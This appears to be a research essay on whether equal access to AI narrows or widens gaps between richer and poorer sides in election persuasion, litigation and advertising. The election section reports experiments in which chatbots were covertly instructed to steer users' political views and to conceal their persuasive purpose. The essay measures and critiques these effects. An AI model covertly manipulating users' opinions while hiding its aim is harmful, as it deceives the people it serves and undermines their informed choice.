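The same work found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and that training and instructions mattered more than the model's size or tailoring the message to the listener. If training makes every conversation 50% more effective, this entry cost is worth paying when it is less than a third of a campaign's budget. That limit is about $333,000 for a campaign with $1 million and $33,000 for one with $100,000. At prices between those limits, only the richer campaign would buy the training. If a vendor pays for the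 training and sells the trained model to everyone at a price per conversation, the richer campaign loses that advantage.

### One cheaper method, two budgets

If persuading a voter costs $100, a campaign with $1 million persuades 10,000 people and a campaign with $100,000 persuades 1,000, a lead of 9,000. If chatbots cut the cost to $60 for both, the campaigns persuade about 16,700 and 1,700 people, and the lead grows to 15,000, although the ratio is still ten to one.

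This assumes the cheap method never runs out of people, which the Prolific estimate of 5,500 votes makes doubtful. Suppose each campaign can persuade only 5,000 voters at $60 each and has to pay $100 for each additional voter. The richer campaign spends $300,000 on the first 5,000 and persuades another 7,000 with its remaining $700,000, for a total of 12,000. The poorer one never reaches the limit and still persuades about 1,700. The richer campaign's lead is now about 10,300 voters, and the ratio has fallen to about seven to one.

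| What both campaigns can buy | Richer side persuades | Poorer side persuades | Lead | Richer side's chance, ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at $100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| Everyone at $60 | 16,700 | 1,700 | 15,000 | 91% |
| First 5,000 each at $60, the rest at $100 | 12,000 | 1,700 | 10,300 | 88% |
| One shared pool of 5,000 at $60, which the richer side buys up | 12,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 92% |
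| First 5,000 each free, the rest at $100 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 71% |

The limit on the cheap audience takes away most of what the richer side would have gained. But this holds only if each side has its own cheap audience of 5,000, for example because each talks mostly to people who already lean its way. If both want the same undecided voters and the richer side reaches them first, the poorer side pays the old price.

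The last row is the most hopeful for a poorer candidate. A small audience that costs nothing to reach adds the same number of votes to each side, so the lead stays at 9,000 and the ratio falls to two and a half to one. Texting voters is nearly free for a campaign that has their phone numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

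### When the persuader already has the audience

Companies that run popular chatbots don't have to pay to reach an audience, since their users come to them. Many people fear that such a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to find out how well that would work. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

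For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these other groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind on the same subject.

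Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Much of the problem was reaching users, even on a platform the researchers controlled. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen universal basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. That raised the share to 60%, and the rest never received the message. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though the researchers had chosen it because it fits naturally into talk about jobs and money. They had rejected subjects such as abortion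 and immigration, which users hardly ever raised.

Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved even the people who received the message by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as users with the fewest openings, but did not change their minds any more.

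Users in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would persuade more people but lose more customers. The experiment used a restrained instruction and no special training, so a determined company could probably have a larger effect. But Velez and colleagues expect effects to be even smaller in a high-profile election, where people hold firmer views.

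Chatbots have few chances to persuade voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Campaigns may have more success by planting favourable material where chatbots search for information. Both sides can try this, but the one with more staff can try it more often.

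### When both sides have an AI persuader

In all these experiments, each listener heard one persuader on an issue, so the results can't show directly whether two equally good AI advocates would cancel each other out.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest when equal access to AI persuasion would cancel out. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling of claims added about the same number of points. If the effects of two opposing persuaders simply subtract, the result depends on the ratio of their numbers of claims, and a tool that triples both numbers leaves it unchanged. This is the ratio form applied to a single voter. But the effects may not simply subtract. A voter might remember the last speaker best, or stop paying attention to both if the messages are too long.

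A more serious problem is that few voters would hear both sides. At $3.68 per conversation, the campaign with $1 million can buy about 272,000 conversations, and the one with $100,000 can buy about 27,000. If each campaign reaches a random selection of a state's 4 million voters, about 1,850 people will talk to both chatbots, and about 270,000 will talk only to the richer campaign's.

The overlap would be larger in practice, since the same sort of people accept invitations to chat, but it would have to be enormous for the two chatbots to offset each other voter by voter. The effects can cancel out only in the total, with some voters moving one way and others the opposite way, and the richer side has ten times as many conversations.

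### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns in 2026 mostly used AI to make videos, and they spent $187 million promoting them. That was under 3% of all advertising spending for the cycle, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion by late October. But the number of AI-made advertisements the group had found rose quickly, from 33 by May to 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October.

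The Wesleyan Media Project arrived at these figures by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for telltale images, so it would miss a script that a chatbot had drafted or any use that never reaches the screen. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists were using AI in April to simulate how voters would react to events and to track opinion across social media, and one operative expected AI agents to phone voters. Democratic operatives were much slower to adopt it, partly out of concern about privacy and their own jobs.

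Production costs are small beside the cost of airtime in the races that attract most of the money. In Rogelberg's October figures, campaigns spent an average of about $620,000 promoting each AI-made video. If a conventional spot would have cost $50,000 to make, AI saved at most the equivalent of about 8% of that promotion spending. According to TV Technology's *Study*, the tracking firm AdImpact projected that broadcast television would take 48% of the cycle's political advertising money and internet television another 23%. Using AI to make a video doesn't lower the price of reaching either audience.

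The same $50,000 would be most of a county candidate's $60,000 budget, which supports campaign professionals' claim that AI lets minor candidates advertise on television. But few of the dollars in the Wesleyan count can have come from such candidates. AI advertisements featured prominently in some of the most expensive races, including the Texas Senate race. Republicans, who paid for most of the AI advertisements, also had more to spend on Senate advertising overall. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports $267 million for Republican candidates and $196 million for Democrats in the two weeks to 11 October.

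Democrats nevertheless won both chambers of Congress, McFall reported the day after the election in *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* (2026). In Texas, James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had run the crayon deepfake. Talarico was the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1988.

Three weeks later, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not changed how people voted. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try. The results show that AI advertisements cannot always overcome unfavourable political conditions, but they are weak evidence that the advertisements had no effect. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and a losing campaign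 may still have gained votes from its advertising. Comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, as Spenkuch and Toniatti did for conventional advertisements, would give better evidence.

The midterms also provide little evidence about equal access, since one party did most of the AI advertising. But that party may still have gained an advantage. According to *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), the lasting product of the cycle is data that AI companies can use to aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. If most of those data describe responses to Republican advertisements, they will probably be most useful to Republican campaigns.

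### How voters react when they know

Voters could make AI persuasion less effective by resisting it once they recognise it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March poll in which 85% of Americans thought AI-made political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, and reports that at least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertisements. But state rules vary so much that many advertisements carry no notice of AI use, according to Franz and Ridout's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). More than 70% of the videos in the October count had none.

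Labelling a chatbot as AI may not make much difference to how well it persuades. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved those who saw no label by 12.6 points out of 100, and those who saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI by 13.1 points. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI, including at least 98% of those who saw no label.

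Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do worked much better. Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This halved the effect, to 6.3 points. These participants also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it. Because the notice disclosed the purpose, method and concealment together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

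If this kind of notice halves the effect of a conversation, the chatbot in the worked example would cost $120 per voter persuaded instead of $60, which is more than the $100 for ordinary advertisements. Both campaigns would go back to advertisements, and the richer side's lead would return from 15,000 voters to 9,000. A rule that binds both sides equally can help the poorer one by making a tool less worth using. Advertisements would probably lose less from a similar notice, because viewers already know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them.

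People also think less of a campaign for using a chatbot, even before they have talked to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Those told the contact would come from a chatbot found it less acceptable than those told it would come from a human, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point worse on a seven-point scale. They were just as willing to take part, however. The harm to a campaign's reputation should largely cancel out if both rivals use chatbots, but if only one does, as was nearly the case in 2026, its opponent benefits.

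Survey answers about willingness are a poor guide to behaviour. The average answer was only slightly below the midpoint of the scale, but fewer than 1% of people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid invitation had a real exchange with the chatbot.

### Verdict

Equal access to AI persuasion increases the richer side's advantage, but only slightly at present. Both sides can afford the AI, and a poor campaign gains an advocate it could never have hired. But each side still has to pay to reach voters, and cheaper persuasion turns the same difference in budgets into a larger difference in votes. Evidence that returns to television advertising stay nearly constant suggests that votes depend more on the difference in spending than on the ratio. If votes depended on the ratio, equal access to AI would leave the richer side's advantage unchanged.

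The richer side gains little from AI because few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot. With the limit of 5,000 cheap votes, AI adds about 1,300 votes to the richer side's lead, or 0.03% of a state with 4 million voters. The advantage would grow if people discussed politics with chatbots as readily as they watch television, or if richer campaigns could buy specially trained persuaders that poorer ones could not afford.

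Equal access to AI makes the contest between rich and poor candidates more even when they can reach voters almost for free, or when making a single advertisement used to consume most of the budget. Both conditions are more likely in local races than in Senate races.

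## Courts: both sides represented, or only one

Campaigns have to pay to reach voters, but a court has to consider whatever either side files. In a lawsuit, the scarce things are evidence, the judge's time and, for many people, a lawyer. If both sides have lawyers, extra legal work on one side can offset extra work on the other. If only one side has a lawyer, a tool that does part of a lawyer's job may give the other side a defence it would otherwise have lacked.

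### When both sides hire lawyers

The clearest evidence that opposing lawyers' work can cancel out comes from pay disputes in New Jersey. Between 1978 and 1995, when a town could not agree on pay with its police officers or firefighters, each side normally submitted a final offer and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared 814 cases by who had a lawyer. Employers won 41% of the time when neither side had one and 45% when both did, a difference that could easily be chance. They won 71% of the time when only they had one and 19% when only the other side did.

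The title refers to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet. Suppose a lawyer costs *x* and moves the expected award by *a* in the client's favour. If only one side hires a lawyer, it gains *a* − *x* and its opponent loses *a*. If both do, the shifts offset each other and each side loses *x*. When *a* is larger than *x*, each side does better by hiring a lawyer, whatever the other does, so both hire one and end up poorer than if neither had.

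In New Jersey *a* was much larger than *x*. After adjusting for both sides' offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. A union typically paid about $5,000 in legal fees and an employer up to $15,000. A permanent raise of 1% was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so hiring a lawyer could pay for itself in a group of five to ten officers. Employers seem to have learned this gradually. Both sides had lawyers in only 30% of cases in 1978, but by the mid-1990s roughly 90% of employers and 90% of unions used them.

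The article also collects figures on three other kinds of dispute.

| Dispute and result | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the opponent has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay disputes: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissed workers' grievances: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Civil claims in Pittsburgh: share of the claim that the plaintiff gets | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
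| Child custody in California: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The Pittsburgh figures show why neither side wants to be the first to give up a lawyer. If a plaintiff's lawyer takes the usual third of the award, the plaintiff keeps 43% of the claim when both sides have lawyers, compared with 60% when neither does. But a plaintiff without a lawyer gets only 24% against a defendant who has one.

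The custody figures fit the pattern less well, since mothers did worse when both parents had lawyers than when neither did. Fathers who hire lawyers are probably the ones who most want custody. A similar problem affects the whole table, because lawyers were not assigned at random. They may turn down weak cases, and their clients would then win more often even if the lawyers made no difference. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in pay disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer.

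If an AI tool worked like one more lawyer on each side, the odds would stay the same. If it were also free, *x* would be zero and there would be no waste, as long as each side did a fixed amount of legal work. But sides that can choose how much to do will do more as it gets cheaper, as in the contest model.

### Why cheaper legal work may not make lawsuits cheaper

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, separate the inputs of legal work, such as lawyers' hours and software, from its outputs, such as motions and briefs, and its outcomes, such as a settled dispute. Clients want outcomes, but AI makes outputs cheaper. Curl and colleagues argue that because the result of a lawsuit depends on how each side's work compares with the other's, both sides may have to produce more to end up where they would have been without AI. Lawyers who bill by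 the hour have little reason to limit the extra work. In a 2017 survey the paper cites, the two sides in patent cases worth less than $1 million typically spent a combined $1 million.

The main historical example is discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents from the other. The side that holds the documents knows what is in them, wants to reveal as little as it can, and has to pay for the search. The requesting side can therefore run up its opponent's costs by asking for far too much, and the responding side can hide the useful pages among thousands of useless ones. One party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make the opposing lawyers ill.

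Digital search made each document much cheaper to search, but the number of documents also grew enormously. Discovery still accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than a thousand pages for each page shown at trial. Companies and their lawyers have an interest in making discovery look expensive, and costs may have risen because the disputes themselves grew. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to show what digitisation caused, but it does show that lawsuits can remain expensive even when the cost of searching a document falls sharply.

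AI could lead to larger discovery requests by making document review cheaper. American judges allow discovery in proportion to the needs of the case, so they may approve larger requests once review costs less. Suppose a small company has $100,000 to review a million documents at $1 each, enough to read a tenth of them. If AI cuts the price to ten cents, the company can read them all, as a richer opponent always could. But if the number of documents then grows to ten million, the small company can again read only a tenth.

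Costs also affect settlements, which end many lawsuits before trial. Other things being equal, the side facing higher costs settles on worse terms. Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $30,000 and the defendant $10,000. The plaintiff should accept anything above $20,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $60,000. The midpoint is $40,000, which is $10,000 less than the claim's average value of $50,000. If AI halves both sides' costs, the range narrows to between $35,000 and $55,000, and the midpoint rises to $45,000. So cheaper legal work helps the side with higher costs as long as neither side uses the savings to do more work. If both do twice as much, the midpoint returns to $40,000.

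Judges have limited time, which restricts how far an arms race between litigants can go. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's rough estimate that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could respond by making it harder to sue, taking longer to decide cases, or delegating work. Some state courts overwhelmed by debt cases have already handed them to assistants or run courtrooms without a judge. Delay favours the side that can wait longer, which is usually the insurer in a dispute with an injured worker.

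Early evidence from federal courts fits the arms race explanation. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing. In cases where everyone had a lawyer, the average number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 18.2 before capable AI arrived to 22.5 by the second quarter of 2025, and the cases did not finish noticeably faster. Shah and Levy can't tell whether lawyers' use of AI caused the increase, but Curl and colleagues would predict one.

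The arms-race argument is weaker outside court. A will has no opponent, and Curl and colleagues expect no arms race there. Contracts fall in between. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. This may reflect lawyers trying to outmanoeuvre each other or, as the law professor John Coates argues, sensible protection against new risks. Courts can also slow the race. A judge can appoint one neutral expert instead of listening to two hired ones, or a neutral official to manage a fight over documents. Like election spending caps, these measures stop both sides from escalating.

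### When only one side has a lawyer

In many American cities and states, 80% to 90% of landlords have a lawyer in housing court, compared with an estimated 3% to 10% of tenants, according to an official of the National League of Cities interviewed by Smart Cities Dive. New York City began to change this by offering free lawyers to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. It introduced the programme a few postcodes at a time, which let researchers compare postcodes that had it with those that did not yet.

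Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, found that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to be evicted and less likely to lose the legal right to their home, and that courts ordered them to pay less. The effects were larger in poorer places. The study covered 727,703 cases, and the programme providing the lawyers raised tenants' likelihood of having one by 88%, according to Princeton University (2022), where Currie teaches. Landry, in *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions*, estimated that evictions fell by 23 percentage points, with no significant rise in rents.

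Free legal help may not always improve the odds of winning, however. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012), a legal aid office run by Harvard law students randomly chose which callers to offer representation in appeals over unemployment benefits. About 76% of the 78 callers who received an offer won, compared with 72% of the 129 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible effect of an offer ranges from six percentage points worse to nine points better, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Some callers without an offer found help elsewhere, which would have narrowed the gap.

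The offer did slow cases by about two weeks, so the roughly one-third of clients whom the state had wrongly denied benefits waited longer for their money.

Greiner and Pattanayak suggest several reasons why good lawyers might make little difference. People who seek out a legal aid office may be unusually capable, the questions may be simple, or the hearings may already be easy for people without lawyers. Help for one side can also provoke a response from the other. The students sometimes had the client request the case file, because a request from a lawyer might have reminded the employer to send its own.

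Two later trials in Massachusetts eviction courts show more clearly that the setting matters. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy compared tenants offered a lawyer for the whole case with tenants offered only limited help. In a district court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered limited help. According to a summary by Legal Aid Research, the offer did not increase the burden on the court. In a housing court, a similar offer made no clear difference.

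The district court lawyers had found tenants early, screened them and fought aggressively. In the housing court, tenants turned up on the day of the hearing and went straight to a housing specialist, who already did part of a lawyer's work by investigating the dispute and pushing both sides towards a deal.

The district court result suggests that an AI tool that only improves the paperwork may leave most of the gap in place. Nearly all the tenants in that trial, including those not offered full representation, got a lawyer's help with their written answer and their requests for documents. These are the tasks a chatbot does best, yet tenants who had a lawyer throughout did much better than those who had only this help.

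Greiner and Pattanayak also reviewed dozens of earlier studies that compared people who had lawyers with people who did not. They concluded that only two, both randomised, were trustworthy, because in the others the people with lawyers probably differed in other ways. That criticism applies to the figures from Pittsburgh and California, but less strongly to the New York studies, which used the programme's gradual spread to make fairer comparisons.

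### Why repeat players come out ahead

The law professor Marc Galanter offered a broader explanation in a 1974 article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers, landlords and lenders, who fight many similar cases, from "one-shotters", who go to court once or twice in their lives. A repeat player often writes the contract that the dispute is about and keeps the records that will prove its case. It has specialists ready and knows the court's staff. It can also refuse to settle a weak claim to discourage the next one.

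Repeat players can also tolerate losing individual cases. A one-shotter facing eviction has to worry about the worst result, while a landlord with a thousand flats needs only a good average. A repeat player can influence the law by settling the cases it would probably lose on appeal and fighting those likely to set a useful precedent. The advantages Galanter describes come mostly from experience and scale, so they would persist even if the one-shotter's lawyer were just as good.

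Suppose a firm buys unpaid consumer debts and files 100,000 similar suits, with an average claim of $1,500. It spends $500,000, or $5 a suit, on software, templates and training. Raising its collections by one percentage point of the amount claimed would bring in $1.5 million, three times what it spent. For a person sued once for $1,500, a one-point improvement is worth $15.

Hiring a lawyer rarely makes financial sense for someone sued over a small debt. In Pittsburgh, a defendant facing a plaintiff with a lawyer saved about 17% of the claim by hiring one too, which is $255 on a $1,500 debt. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which American lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour, so the saving would not pay for one hour at that rate.

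Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in debt suits lose by default because they don't respond, even though many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. It can still look complicated. New York lets people respond by ticking boxes on a form, but one box asks whether they want to invoke "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue.

A free AI tool can explain that word, find the deadline and draft the response. Suppose that, because of it, 20,000 of the 70,000 people who would have defaulted respond instead. If a quarter of them defeat the claim, 5,000 people win who would otherwise have lost. The firm also has to handle 20,000 contested cases. At $200 of a lawyer's time each, that costs $4 million, and the firm may drop the weakest suits.

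The tool doesn't give the defendant the account records, which the firm holds, or time off work for a hearing. It also doesn't let the defendant spread work over many cases, as the firm can. If thousands of defendants use the same few chatbots, they will raise similar defences in their answers, and the firm can write one good reply and use it thousands of times.

The firm can use AI as well. Debt collectors automated long before chatbots, and cheap computerised filing helped raise the number of debt suits in America from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Suppose AI reduces the share of defendants who default from 70% to 50% but also makes filing so cheap that the firm files 200,000 suits instead of 100,000. Each defendant is less likely to default, but the number who lose by default rises from 70,000 to 100,000.

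The law may keep better tools away from defendants. American states forbid people from practising law without a licence, and it is unclear how that applies to AI. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in the debt form and won a court order protecting its work, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2025. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has for years faced suits accusing it of practising law without a licence. Anyone can ask a general chatbot about a debt suit, but an organisation that builds a tool for these defendants takes a legal risk.

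### The people who have no help now

The obvious objection to Curl and colleagues is that an arms race needs two sides able to compete. Two corporations that both get better software may gain no advantage over each other. But the software gives some defence to a person who would otherwise have ignored a summons, and that matters more than any later improvement. Under the ratio form, a side that does nothing is certain to lose, and default judgments come close to that in practice.

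Curl and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it is easy to see how AI could help people answer debt suits, and they blame regulation for hindering this. The remaining dispute is over how much a first document helps someone's case. The best evidence comes from people who file federal lawsuits without a lawyer, known as pro se litigants.

For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that this share increased to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year before capable AI to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, whose numbers almost doubled, and was mostly in simpler kinds of case such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent suits and other complex categories hardly changed. Strom (2026) reports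 in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that the law firm Fisher Phillips found a 49% rise in employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025.

Nobody can prove that AI caused the surge, because everyone got access to the tools at about the same time. But the timing and the kinds of case fit that explanation. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

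More people are getting into court, but they are not winning more often. Among cases that involved a party without a lawyer and ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before capable AI and about 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) flagged complaints that combined three marks of AI prose: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and unusually varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged ones contained 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Courts nevertheless dismissed 61% of the flagged cases that had ended and 54% of the rest. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of the 333 others.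 These numbers are too small to show whether AI changed the chance of winning.

These figures don't show that using AI makes a plaintiff lose. People who use a chatbot may have weaker cases, and many recent cases are still open. The flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people new to the sample, who may know less about court procedure than people who sue regularly.

Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, describes working at a defence firm in Minneapolis and seeing more filings that looked professional but were legally unsound. This matches Cohen-Sasson's numbers, though a lawyer who works for defendants is not a neutral witness. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), people without lawyers often don't know procedure, which is a different skill from reasoning about law. Courts have also found invented case citations in their AI-assisted filings.

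Lawyers, too, have cited cases that ChatGPT made up, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two of them and their firm $5,000 for it. But a law firm can pay for a legal database and for someone to check that each case exists, while a person without a lawyer may not know to check. This gap resembles the one between stronger and weaker shop owners in Kenya who had the same AI adviser.

A capable user can do better. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, and his son used AI to draft suits over the treatment of Asian American applicants and have had some early success. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI "a game changer". He is not a typical litigant, though. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who qualified to have their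 court fees waived fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release, so the surge in filings without lawyers does not seem to come mainly from the poorest people.

### Documents produced and cases won

By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating more than two and a half times as many docket entries per court as before capable AI, but the share of those people who won had hardly changed. The usual error in judging AI in the courts is to count documents produced instead of cases won, which could make this increase look like a large gain in access to justice.

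If the win rate stays the same while twice as many people sue, about twice as many win something, so a steady win rate doesn't mean that nothing has changed. Shah and Levy count over 900 settlements a quarter among cases that ended within 180 days, up from about 390. Some of those plaintiffs would probably never have sued without AI, and a settlement may have brought them money or a changed decision.

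Some settlements may also reflect the defendant's legal costs more than the strength of the claim. Suppose a plaintiff using free AI has a 5% chance of winning $20,000, and the defendant's lawyers would charge $15,000 to take the case to trial. The plaintiff should accept anything over $1,000 and the defendant should pay anything under $16,000, so a settlement halfway between is $8,500 for a claim worth $1,000. In this example, the side without a lawyer puts pressure on the side with one. Galanter's account implies that a defendant who expects many such suits has a reason to refuse, because paying one plaintiff encourages others. The small rise in the share of cases that settle suggests that most defendants have not given in.

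More cases also mean more work for judges. In *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a note to business clients, the law firm ArentFox Schiff says federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the judiciary. Shah and Levy find that cases are not taking longer so far. If they start to, the delay will hurt someone with a strong claim and no savings more than it will hurt a company.

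### Verdict

When both sides have lawyers of similar quality and similar budgets, equal access to AI mostly cancels out. The best evidence comes from the New Jersey arbitrations, where results were nearly the same when both sides had lawyers as when neither did. Clients may not save money, since lawyers can do more work when each task costs less. Equal access increases the richer side's advantage when that side can use the tool to expand the dispute faster than its opponent can respond. Limits on discovery can prevent this.

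When only one side has a lawyer, AI can make the contest more equal, but mainly at the first step. It is most promising for a defendant who has a simple, valid defence but would otherwise lose by default. I expect it to help much less where a case depends on evidence or a hearing, as the Massachusetts eviction trial suggests. In the federal evidence, more plaintiffs entered court, but their chance of winning there was no better. The gain is also easily lost against a repeat player, because a firm that files 100,000 suits has the resources to study every new defence, while each defendant gets to use it once.

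## Commercial advertising: rival brands, advertising auctions and the cost of testing

Rival companies can both gain from advertising, whereas a lawsuit that goes to judgment usually has a loser. A coffee advertisement may help every coffee seller if it persuades tea drinkers to try coffee, but if it only attracts a rival's customers, the rival loses what the advertiser gains. So whether the gains from a better advertising tool cancel out when rivals all have it depends first on where the extra customers come from.

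### Customers taken and customers added

In 1919 the economist Alfred Marshall called advertising "constructive" when it tells people that a product exists, where to find it and what it does, and "combative" when it repeats a message to take buyers from a rival. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts later theories into three views. In the persuasive view, advertising creates brand loyalty, so buyers care less about price and newcomers find it harder to enter the market. In the informative view, it tells buyers about products and prices they would otherwise have to search for, which helps newcomers. The complementary view treats advertising as part of what people enjoy about a product, such as the prestige of a well-known label. Bagwell concludes that no single view fits every market.

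Suppose two coffee chains in a town have 1,000 customers each. If each runs a campaign that takes 100 customers from the other, both still have 1,000 customers and have paid for a campaign. If each campaign brings in 100 people who used to make coffee at home, both chains have 1,100. A tool that doubles the power of both campaigns leaves customer numbers unchanged in the first, combative case. In the second, constructive case, it gives each chain 1,200 customers, as long as enough people in the town still make coffee at home. *Advertising, Brand Preferences, and Market Structures* points out that companies can double or triple their marketing budgets, but consumers can rarely increase their viewing time or spending by as much.

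Constructive advertising can also change which brands win. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* used Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at children to study what advertising does for new brands. In its model, advertising tells people that a brand exists, so a ban should protect well-known brands. Consistent with this, older and better-known cereals took a larger share of the market under the ban, at the expense of newer ones. In that market, letting every brand advertise helped newer brands compete with established ones.

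### What happened after the 1971 cigarette ban

American law banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 2 January 1971. The cancelling argument can be applied in reverse here, because the ban took the same tool away from every company at once. If the advertisements had only moved smokers between brands, the companies should have saved money and together sold as many cigarettes as before.

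Doron (1979) argues in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* that the companies expected this. Six of them held more than 99% of the market. They seldom competed on price, because they made a profit of about one and a half cents a pack and a one-cent price cut would have taken two-thirds of it. They competed through advertising, which a Philip Morris executive described as a way to switch smokers between brands. In 1969 the industry offered to stop advertising on television and radio by the following September if Congress exempted the joint withdrawal from antitrust law. Like the New Jersey towns and unions that all hired lawyers, the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a law allowed them all to stop. A stockbroker's report estimated that a ban in 1968 would have raised that year's earnings per share by between 25% and more than 60%, depending on the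 company.

The savings may not have lasted. Doron reports that the industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that spending stayed well below its 1964–71 average over the next five years. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, finds the same sharp fall but says that spending passed its old level within five years. They may be counting different things, but Qi's later and more systematic work is probably the better guide. Qi attributes 74% of the recovery to industry dynamics, the way rivals keep reacting to one another over time, and 26% to learning. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) describes a shift of spending from broadcasting to print.

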